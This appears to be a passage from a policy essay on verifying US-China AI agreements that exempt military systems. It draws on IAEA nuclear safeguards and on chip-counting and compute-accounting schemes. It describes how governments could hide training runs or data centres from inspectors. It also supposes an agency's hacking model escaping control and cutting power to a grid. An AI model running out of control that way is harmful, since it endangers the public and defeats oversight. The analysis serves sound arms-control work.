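The two governments agreed in May 2026 to resume talks, and this time economic officials did the preparation. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). American officials were worried that China would develop a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, and wanted to raise the alleged distillation of American models, according to a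 source in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Such a model would be equally dangerous to an American power grid whether it belonged to a Chinese company or a Chinese intelligence agency.

### Two texts for one agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House then published its account of the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The passages on AI are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), while the Chinese ministry announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and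 a channel for "AI incidents". The Americans expected the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese expected it "in" November.

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China did not use it in its own text, although its foreign ministry said it "respects" the American choice, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The difference is harmless in talks but could matter a great deal in a treaty. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so a government could argue that an accident with an ordinary model was not a "super intelligence" incident.

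Neither passage mentions military systems. A separate closing paragraph in the Chinese ministry's text says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, but it does not mention AI. Its placement suggests that Chinese officials saw the AI and military channels as separate matters, though this is weak evidence about what the AI channel covers.

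The agreement also gives neither side a right to test anything. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). His objection would apply most directly to an international inspectorate. It does not rule out a bilateral exchange of tests, but he did not propose one.

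### What happened in November

As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent expected the Americans to bring up pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. China's September summary mentioned neither subject. Of the two, pre-release checks would be closer to model access, though each government could promise to check only its own companies' models.

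Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and discussed AI themselves. They agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief report that does not explain what the guardrails are. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without defining it. It is unclear whether officials also held a session of the new dialogue that month or the leaders' conversation took its place.

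Bessent described the most specific result on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives three slightly different versions of what he said: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

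These versions would permit different things. For example, a commander might order an attack on an airfield and send 50 drones that choose their own targets when they arrive. This would satisfy the last version, because a human launched the operation. It would probably violate the one about "any military decisions", because each drone decides alone what to hit. Whether it is autonomous "for major military actions" depends on whether the action is the whole attack or each strike. The only account is Bessent's, and it is not enough to establish which version the two presidents had in mind.

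Even if the parties agreed on a wording, it would be difficult to verify compliance by testing models. An inspector with white-box access to a targeting model could learn how well it identifies aircraft, but not whether an officer reviews its suggestions. To learn that, the inspector would need the army's procedures and logs of real operations, which armies guard at least as closely as their models. If the logs showed an officer approving each target after two seconds, the parties would also have to decide whether that counted as involvement.

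The commitments so far compare as follows.

| Commitment | What it concerns | Does it cover military systems? | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima understanding, November 2024 | A use: deciding to use nuclear weapons | Yes | None |
| AI or SI dialogue, September 2026 | Talks on risks and benefits | Not stated | None |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Accidents and other events involving AI | Not stated | None |
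| Military crisis memorandum, promised September 2026 | Communication between armed forces | Yes, but the promise does not mention AI | None stated |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | A use: military decisions and operations | Yes | None in Bessent's account |

The two commitments that clearly cover military AI concern its use. None of the five commitments limits how capable a military model may be, so none would require a government to reveal C_ex, the ability of its best excluded model, or to keep C_ex below a threshold.

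### Whether a military accident must be reported

The published texts do not settle whether a government would have to use the incident channel to report that its intelligence agency's hacking model had spread beyond its target and shut down part of the other country's power grid. Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give.

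Bessent's statements favour a broad reading. In EconoTimes's paraphrase, he spoke of either government notifying the other of a serious incident involving "its SI models". The United States had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents serious enough to count as national security threats, regardless of who owned the model. A government agency's runaway model would fit both descriptions.

But opening a channel does not oblige either side to use it. When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, neither had a duty to call. In 1971 they signed a separate agreement that required each to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. That duty plainly covered military systems, since only militaries had nuclear weapons. The 2026 texts resemble the 1963 agreement more than the 1971 one.

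A government whose secret model caused the blackout would have reasons both to call and to keep quiet. A warning could keep the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack, a danger that a Chinese expert raises in aisafetychina's *China US launch AI dialogue*. EconoTimes describes an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in which Christopher LaRoche makes a similar point about the lack of shared criteria for deciding when to give notice. But calling would also mean admitting that the agency had been hacking foreign networks and had lost control of a model while doing so.

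A limited report could reduce this conflict. The caller could say that the intrusion was unintended and identify the affected computers, without describing the model or its original target. The victim could then begin repairs and would have some reason to delay retaliating, though it might not believe the message, particularly if the two countries were already close to war.

Such reports would add little to what testers know about a country's capability. A report that a model had broken into a well-defended network would establish a lower bound on C, the ability of the country's best model. But a year without reports would establish almost nothing, because the country might have had no accidents or might have kept them secret.

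### Where civilian AI ends in China

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has worked with commercial models that anyone can download. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, into ChatBIT, a model intended for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's terms forbade military use, but a company can hardly enforce such a rule once it has published a model's weights. The researchers' paper does not show that soldiers ever used ChatBIT. Stronger evidence of demand came in October 2025, when Reuters reported that a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights.

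One part of the problem is easier than it was with Claude, because a foreign institute can download an open-weight model, examine it with white-box access and train it further without Chinese permission. The American testing centre evaluated several DeepSeek models this way in 2025. If the PLA has adapted one of them, testers can estimate how much more capable it became by adapting the model themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. They still cannot rule out that the PLA, or a company working for it, has a stronger unpublished model.

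Open weights also give the two governments unequal reasons to want an access agreement. The United States can already study many of China's best models in depth, but China cannot study the leading American models in the same way because their weights are secret. China would therefore learn more from mutual white-box access than the United States would. Brookings lists China's access to American models among the issues the two sides need to address for their talks to succeed.

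The line is harder to draw around organisations than around published models. Under military–civil fusion, which Xi made a national strategy in the 2010s, the Chinese government encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology and research. Suppose a university laboratory trains a navigation model with a civilian grant, and the navy then pays the same staff to adapt it for submarines. An owner rule would leave the laboratory's model open to testing until the navy took a copy, while a facility rule might close the whole laboratory to inspectors because of the navy's project.

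China could cite military-civil fusion to argue that a company's work for the PLA puts the company's models under the military exclusion. The United States could reply that fusion means no Chinese developer is truly civilian, and ask to inspect all of them. Either argument would make the term "civilian" a poor basis for a treaty.

Military-civil fusion is less complete than its name suggests. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Kania and Laskai argue that the policy is partly an attempt to overcome barriers between Chinese companies and the armed forces, and that it is inspired by how American companies already work with the Pentagon. A Chinese company may therefore have no military customers, but an outsider would have trouble confirming this because the government does not publish every contract.

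OpenAI's models are going onto the Pentagon's classified networks, so a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why OpenAI should count as civilian if Alibaba does not. Americans can answer that Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's terms and sued the government, which a Chinese company would be very unlikely to do. This shows that American companies have more independence, but it does little to reassure China, because the Pentagon bought models from Anthropic's competitors instead.

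China also distrusts the companies' safety warnings. When Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September, the Chinese leadership and state-backed media criticised him for "fearmongering" to give the United States an advantage, according to ChinaTechNews. Trump had dismissed similar fears as a conspiracy to help China. Each side would view an offer of mutual testing from the other with the same suspicion.

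Chinese law formally distinguishes civilian from military networks. The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to separate rules from the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and the Data Security Law does the same for military data. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public.

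As in the United States, this division limits what civilian officials can promise. The internet regulator, which took part in the Geneva talks, could describe how it checks a company's chatbot before release, but it would have no authority to give foreigners access to a PLA network and might know nothing about the models running there.

### The separate track for military AI

Governments discuss military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. At the 2023 summit in The Hague, the United States and China endorsed a call to action. In Seoul the next year, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a longer text. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a set of 20 principles. Neither the United States nor China signed, Reuters reported, although Britain, France and Germany did.

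The non-binding principles affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for testing and risk assessment. They also encouraged governments to share information on how they oversee military AI, but only where consistent with national security. A signatory could have met that commitment by publishing a description of its review process, without showing anyone a model or a test score. American and Chinese signatures would have been a useful statement of shared standards, but would not have opened either country's military models to inspection.

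Britain has since proposed an agreement that could cover both tracks. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would address human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Each could apply to an army as well as a company, so whether the compact covers armed forces will depend on the negotiated text. Independent checks would be the hardest to extend to armies, given American resistance to outside control and both American and Chinese secrecy.

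Keeping military AI separate from talks about commercial models has practical advantages. A dispute over Taiwan or a naval collision can interrupt military talks for months, as happened in August 2022, when China cancelled several military exchanges after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Talks about commercial models are more likely to survive such a dispute if they do not depend on military officials. Civilian officials can also discuss a shared danger, such as criminals using AI to design a pathogen, without deciding what either military may do.

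Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has made a version of this case. It considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and suggests that the two countries look for red lines both can accept. It treats cooperation on non-military AI as a separate task. It also recommends unofficial talks in which scholars and retired officers work on questions that governments are not ready to negotiate. Participants in such talks can explore what a rule might mean, but they cannot give anyone access to a model. Brookings and Tsinghua have run talks of this kind on AI in national security for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant described the context as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

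The disadvantage of separate tracks is that each can leave the same models to the other. In the civilian track, governments discuss the dangerous abilities of models but may treat military models as outside its scope. In the military track, they discuss how commanders should use AI and say little about what the models can do. An intelligence agency's best hacking model could therefore escape both. A civilian-only agreement would not cover it because it is not on sale. Even if it is the most dangerous model in the country, it may also comply with every rule about human involvement, since an officer can approve each operation.

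The case for excluding military systems from model access is fairly strong. Neither government would open its military models now, and insisting on it could keep both sides from testing commercial ones. The case for excluding them from accident reporting is much weaker. When a model breaks into a hospital or a power station, the victim cannot tell at first whether a company, a criminal or an army was running it, and the risk of mistaken retaliation is greatest if it was an army. The two governments could state that the incident channel applies to any model under their control or run from their territory, without saying which models those are. This would require no inspections, and an incident report could leave out the model's owner.

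## Nuclear safeguards that leave out military material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear plants since the early 1960s. Governments have always kept some military activities out of its reach, and what inspectors can conclude depends on the country. Most countries have promised never to build nuclear weapons and must declare all their nuclear material, so the IAEA can support a claim that they have no such weapons. In a country that already has nuclear weapons, inspections show almost nothing about the arsenal.

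### How inspectors account for uranium and plutonium

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which has an unusually large share of the isotope uranium-235. Producing either takes specialised industrial plants. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb.

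The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Inspectors try to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material early enough for other governments to react.

The method resembles stocktaking. A plant's operator measures the nuclear material that enters and leaves, and periodically measures what is there. Inspectors audit the records, take measurements of their own and calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

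MUF = B + I − O − E,

where B is the stock at the beginning of the period, I is what came in, O is what went out and E is the stock at the end. If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find 517 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

A small amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) may only reflect measurement error. In a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which can reveal that someone moved material even when measurements don't detect a loss.

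*Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a collection of the IAEA's legal texts, includes a rule from the 1960s that forbids the agency to give inspection data to other states, with limited exceptions. Foreign governments mostly see the conclusions and must trust the inspectors about the data they don't see.

### Iraq before 1991 and the Additional Protocol

Balanced nuclear material accounts prove little if a state has not declared everything. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, without finding any missing. Iraqi scientists were also working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at undeclared plants elsewhere. The accounts balanced because this secret programme did not depend on the material inspectors were counting. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN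 Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered the programme.

Iraq also planned to misuse its declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from inspected reactor fuel and build a bomb. It hoped to finish before inspectors could raise the alarm, but American-led bombing interrupted the work in January 1991. Even with perfect accounts, a diversion can go unnoticed until the next inspection.

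Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that comprehensive agreements alone repeatedly failed to reveal secret plants, although in each case the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. The IAEA could already request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but it seldom did, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states may add to their safeguards agreements. A state that adopts it declares much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for particles of enriched uranium, which are very hard to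 clean away.

According to Baker, inspectors decide where to look by analysing their own limited information and using voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. Leads also come from outside government. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, after which the IAEA inspected and found that Iran had broken its obligations.

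By June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA. The planned US-Saudi nuclear deal would provide weaker safeguards. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Short notice makes it harder to hide cheating at a declared plant, but it would not have helped inspectors find Iraq's undeclared ones.

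### The difference between "all" and "declared"

The IAEA's findings for 2024 depended on each state's safeguards agreement and on how far the agency's evaluation of that state had gone. It reached the following conclusions for 190 states.

| States | Number | Finding for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No-weapons pledge, Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
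| No-weapons pledge, Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| No-weapons pledge, no Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Little or no nuclear material, outdated simplified agreement | 15 | None |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
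| The five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Safeguarded material in selected plants remained in peaceful activities, or the state had withdrawn it as its agreement allows |

Only the finding about "all" material is a claim that the state has nothing undeclared. To support it, the IAEA must account for what the state declared and look for signs of anything it did not, which can take years. The European Union (2026) noted that the IAEA had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had granted the necessary access.

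Baker found no known major failures of the combined system, in which states have both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. That is encouraging, though an undiscovered programme would not appear in the record.

An assurance also lapses if inspectors lose access. The IAEA (2026) reported in June that it had been unable to verify 440 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year. At the 60% enrichment Iran had reached, this is more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA knew how much uranium Iran had in June 2025, but it could no longer confirm where the uranium was or what Iran had done with it.

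### Voluntary offers and the American exclusion

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. According to the preamble to Britain's current safeguards agreement (UK Government, 2018), states without nuclear weapons have agreed to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, while NPT members in general have agreed only to "co-operate in facilitating" safeguards.

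Each nuclear-weapon state has made a "voluntary offer", under which it gives the IAEA a list of civilian plants and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The IAEA selects only a few, because its budget is limited and these states have made no pledge to forgo nuclear weapons that it would need to verify. The state can later withdraw material, so an empty storeroom may be lawful. This arrangement resembles a facility rule in which the host decides what goes on the list.

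Inspectors can conclude that the material they monitored stayed in peaceful use or left under the agreed procedure, but they cannot determine how much plutonium the state holds elsewhere or how many warheads it has. The United States announced that it had 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. If it had secretly built a thousand more, the IAEA's finding would have been the same.

The American Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, has a broader exclusion. The United States accepted the model text but need not apply it where doing so would give inspectors access to activities of "direct national security significance", or to places and information associated with them. The United States alone decides when the exclusion applies. The exclusion resembles a rule based on purpose, but it also covers associated places, so it can keep inspectors out of civilian buildings.

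The protocol still produces useful information. For example, the United States reports its exports of specialised nuclear equipment, which can help inspectors notice that another country is buying parts for an enrichment plant. But inspectors cannot conclude that the United States has no undeclared nuclear activities, and its weapons laboratories lawfully carry out many such activities.

The exclusion also makes a refusal less informative. If Japan turned inspectors away from a suspicious building, the refusal would itself be a warning, because Japan has no general right to keep nuclear work secret. The United States has that right, so inspectors would learn very little from being turned away there. A foreign tester who was refused access to a model on a classified American network would also learn very little.

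### Submarine fuel and paragraph 14

The NPT bars most members from making nuclear explosives but does not prohibit other military uses of nuclear energy, such as powering a navy's submarines with reactors. According to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2023), this is why the committee that negotiated the standard safeguards agreement wrote paragraph 14, which lets a state take material out of safeguards for such uses.

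A state withdrawing material must tell the IAEA and confirm that it will not use the material in weapons or break any earlier promise of peaceful use. The state and the IAEA then agree on when safeguards will stop and resume. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, but the IAEA does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

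No state has yet completed such an arrangement. Australia may be the first, under the AUKUS partnership with Britain and the United States, which plan to supply it with submarines and, for those built in Australia, complete welded power units. British and American naval reactors use weapons-grade uranium, and outside experts estimate that each reactor contains several hundred kilograms, enough for many bombs.

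The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) describes unusually extensive preparations in Australia. Inspectors visited a naval base and the planned construction site in May 2023, and have since collected environmental samples and studied satellite images. They are discussing with Australia how to protect classified information while verifying the nuclear material before it leaves safeguards, and exactly when the exclusion begins and ends. A broad reading of the exclusion could cover storage and maintenance as well as submarines at sea.

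The talks were still open in June 2026, when Australia updated the IAEA's board on behalf of all three partners. According to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026), the partners expect the IAEA to be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or carried out undeclared nuclear activities.

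That claim is ambitious because inspectors will probably not be able to weigh the uranium inside a secret reactor. It is plausible largely because they can still inspect the rest of the country. To make a bomb, Australia would have to bring a submarine into a dockyard, remove the radioactive core and chemically extract the uranium. Australia has no plant for chemical extraction, and inspectors can look for signs that it has built one.

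The declared total sets an upper bound on what the excluded side could do, which civilian AI testing does not. If a state withdraws 500 kg of uranium-235 that inspectors have already verified, it could divert at most 500 kg, or 20 significant quantities, which is still a dangerous amount. If inspectors cannot verify the initial amount, the limit depends on the honesty of the state or its supplier.

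China has repeatedly put AUKUS on the IAEA board's agenda, arguing that two nuclear-weapon states should not transfer weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) answers that the NPT permits transfers at any enrichment level if the material is not for nuclear weapons and the states meet their safeguards obligations. The partners' reading of the treaty is better, but China's worry about precedent is harder to dismiss, because a later applicant may have its own enrichment plants and a less open government.

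InDepthNews predicted that the arrangements for Australia and Brazil would affect later applicants, and named South Korea as a possible one. In September 2026 South Korea formally asked to begin paragraph 14 talks for a submarine it hopes to launch in the mid-2030s (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). Two months later its government said that the IAEA had "positively assessed" the country's cooperation (Jung, *IAEA gives positive assessment of S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project*, 2026). That assessment covered cooperation at an early stage, and the arrangement still has to be negotiated.

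### India's separation plan

India never joined the NPT and has nuclear weapons. In 2006, as part of a nuclear trade deal with the United States, it agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones. Of 22 power reactors in operation or under construction, it offered to place 14 under IAEA safeguards by 2014. The other eight stayed outside safeguards, as did its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. India also kept the sole right to decide whether any future reactor was civilian.

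Inspectors can conclude that the 14 Indian reactors and other listed items remained in peaceful use, but they cannot say how much plutonium India has made in its other reactors. India's agreement follows the older IAEA model for named items, which rules out any military purpose. It is stricter than Australia's in one respect, because India may not use safeguarded material even to fuel a submarine.

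Supporters of the plan pointed out that the IAEA had previously inspected only four of India's working power reactors. Critics replied that foreign uranium for the civilian reactors would free India's own uranium for weapons. Suppose a country mines 300 tonnes of uranium a year and its civilian reactors use 250, leaving 50 for military use. If it imports 200 tonnes for those reactors, it has 250 tonnes of its own uranium left for military use. Inspectors would correctly report no violation, because all the imported uranium stays in peaceful use.

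The same substitution could happen with AI. If foreign companies supply computing power for a country's hospitals and universities, the government can give more of its own to the armed forces. Checks under an agreement could confirm that every imported machine was used peacefully and still not reveal this shift.

### Why weapon states accepted inspectors

Inspections in weapon states reveal little about weapons. Their main purpose was fairness to states without nuclear weapons. During the NPT negotiations, industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would burden their nuclear companies and expose trade secrets while American and British competitors avoided inspection. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear plants to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer.

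The inspections also let the IAEA practice in weapon states, which had some of the largest and most advanced plants. Inspectors could test measuring methods at these plants before relying on them in countries where a failure would matter more.

Trade provided another reason for inspections. Australia sells uranium only for peaceful use and requires China to keep Australian uranium within civilian plants covered by China's agreement with the IAEA. Inspections help Australia show its voters that its exports are not going into bombs, though they cannot prevent the substitution that worried India's critics.

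All three reasons could apply to a civilian-only AI agreement. A middle power such as South Korea might object to opening its companies' models to foreign testers if American and Chinese companies escaped the same tests. Testers could develop their methods on commercial models, as Trager and colleagues suggested. Buyers could also gain some confidence in foreign models used in banks or hospitals. The agreement could serve these purposes without revealing anything about military AI, and governments should not claim that it does reveal anything about it.

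### Uranium cannot be copied

The accounting equation works because nuclear material is physically conserved. If someone removes x kilograms from a plant, E falls by x and the MUF rises by x. But if an army copies Heron, the invented commercial model from the earlier example, the company still has its one model. Its stock doesn't change, no matter how many more copies the army makes.

Because of this, an AI inspector cannot detect diversion by checking that everything on the civilian side is still there. No one can use the number of models the military took to calculate how much it could do with them, either. A withdrawal of 500 kg of uranium limits how many bombs can be made from it, but one set of weights can run on as many machines as the military has.

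Paragraph 14 also relies on material such as uranium returning to civilian use, when inspectors can measure it. A government that returns an AI model, however, may have kept a copy, and it would be extremely difficult to prove that every copy is gone.

When an army takes a copy of Heron, testers can still examine the company's version, whereas inspectors lose access to uranium that a state withdraws for a submarine.

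Nuclear safeguards depend on scarcity as much as on conservation. Iraq needed large buildings, specialised equipment and a great deal of electricity to enrich uranium, and its plants left physical traces, whereas a finished AI model can fit on a few storage drives. The closest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chips that developers use to train and run models, so Baker's lessons for AI concern chips. The match is imperfect because developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of computing, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly.

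The political difference between nuclear safeguards and an agreement on AI capabilities may be greater than the physical one. The IAEA can conclude that 75 states have no undeclared nuclear material because those states gave up nuclear weapons and agreed to declare all their nuclear material. No major power has given up military AI. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would both resemble nuclear-weapon states, and inspectors would have no basis for a finding about all their models.

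### What an AI agreement could borrow

An AI agreement could require a notice like the one in paragraph 14. A government that took a commercial model into military service would report the model's name, the date and whether it planned to train the model further, without describing the mission. Testers would then know which public models to study most closely. The company's delivery records could partly verify the report, but they would not show copies the military made later. The United States has publicly named several companies whose models it uses on classified networks, although another government might object that even the model's name is secret.

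The older IAEA rules also cover material that a plant produces from safeguarded material, such as plutonium made in safeguarded uranium fuel. Drafters could apply the same principle to descendants of a model. If Heron is open to testing, Heron-D, which the army made by training Heron further, would also be open unless the government formally withdrew it. This would prevent an army from removing a model from the agreement by altering and renaming it. Enforcement would be harder than with plutonium, because testers may not be able to tell that one model descends from another, particularly if the army trained the second only on the first model's answers.

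Testers could also borrow the IAEA's careful wording and report that "the commercial models submitted for testing scored below 70." Subject to the limits of the tests, that is all they would have established. "The country's commercial models scored below 70" would be misleading if the government had withheld some of them.

Baker argues more broadly that governments should start with an incomplete inspection system whose powers they can expand later. Nuclear inspections began with research reactors and grew to cover all of a state's nuclear plants, and governments strengthened them again after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon. This history supports Baker's argument for states without nuclear weapons. But in the five nuclear-weapon states, the exclusion of military material from IAEA inspection has hardly narrowed since the 1980s, apart from experiments in measuring secret warhead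 components.

Weapon states have opened some military sites to each other under separate treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles and then of long-range ones. Baker cites this as another case of gradual expansion. Inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build them, and each side had equal access to the other's missiles. But Wasil and colleagues report that Russia halted inspections under the last of these treaties in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. An AI agreement that begins with commercial models could set a date for reconsidering the military exclusion, but the nuclear record gives little reason to expect a major power to narrow it without the same access in return.

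## Counting chips when military data centres are exempt

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a leading AI model. Few companies can make these chips, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Many proposals for checking AI agreements therefore begin by counting chips. If the count included military chips, it might provide an upper bound U on the ability of the best excluded model, which civilian testing cannot do.

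The calculation is possible because a chip has a top speed. If N chips can each perform r operations a second, and training uses a fraction u of that speed for t seconds, together they complete

F = N × r × u × t

operations. F is the training compute. Someone who knows how many chips an exempt data centre holds can work out the largest training run it could have completed, without knowing what it actually ran. The result is only as good as the count, and it limits a model's ability only as far as ability depends on F.

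### From the factory to the data centre

The count would start at the factory. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. They point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML builds the machines needed to print them. Inspectors would also have to watch China's growing supply chain.

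Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type and number, and their serial numbers where possible. Governments would have to announce any transfer 14 days ahead, and a broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction.

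Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer may be able to spread one training run across many buildings. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, which makes sales records especially useful for military AI. Smuggling makes these records less reliable, and the same team estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

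Satellite images and electricity data can reveal large undeclared sites. An H100 draws 700 watts, and a data centre with many thousands of them needs substations and transmission lines that satellites can see. A government could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible. It could also hide the chips in a facility that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters to check that nobody has converted them. They think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000.

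Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still need to check what it is used for. Baker and colleagues describe a method called compute accounting, in which inspectors measure how long the chips were active and compare the total with the work the operator declared. Suppose a data centre ran 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declared one training run of 10^25 operations. At 10^15 operations a second per chip and 50% utilisation, that run would use about 5.6 million chip-hours. The other 1.6 million would be enough for a secret run of about 3 × 10^24 operations.

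The gap may have an innocent explanation. If the chips reached only 40% utilisation, the declared run took 6.9 million chip-hours and very little chip time is unaccounted for. But inspectors have to assume high utilisation, or an operator could blame inefficiency for time it had spent on a secret run. Baker and colleagues accept that methods like this have wide margins of error. Inspectors would also need to check that the declared run really took place, by repeating random parts of it on computers that both sides trust.

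Baker and colleagues' full scheme has six layers, each meant to work even if the others fail. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images only supplement these layers, because a government might build a data centre underwater or disguise it as something else. Much of the technical equipment still needs development and testing, but governments could begin interviewing staff fairly quickly.

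Almost every part of this scheme would be weaker at an exempt site. Inspectors could not install meters or ask what the chips were doing. A whistleblower who revealed a huge secret training run would be reporting something the agreement allowed. Sales records, satellite images and spying would still work, but they mostly reveal how many chips the site has.

### How the proposals treat armed forces

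MIRI's draft treaty has no military exemption. Its rule on registering chips covers military clusters. Each government would also promise not to conduct any training run above 10^24 operations or permit one by "any entity within its jurisdiction", which includes its army and intelligence agencies. The limit is low, slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

The rules on smaller training runs would also be intrusive for an army. For runs above 10^22 operations, a government would have to show the training code and data to the treaty's technical staff and get written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop the Pentagon from training even a modest model on intelligence reports. The draft treaty allows inspectors only supervised access to the data and forbids them to take any of it away, but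 this is unlikely to satisfy an intelligence agency.

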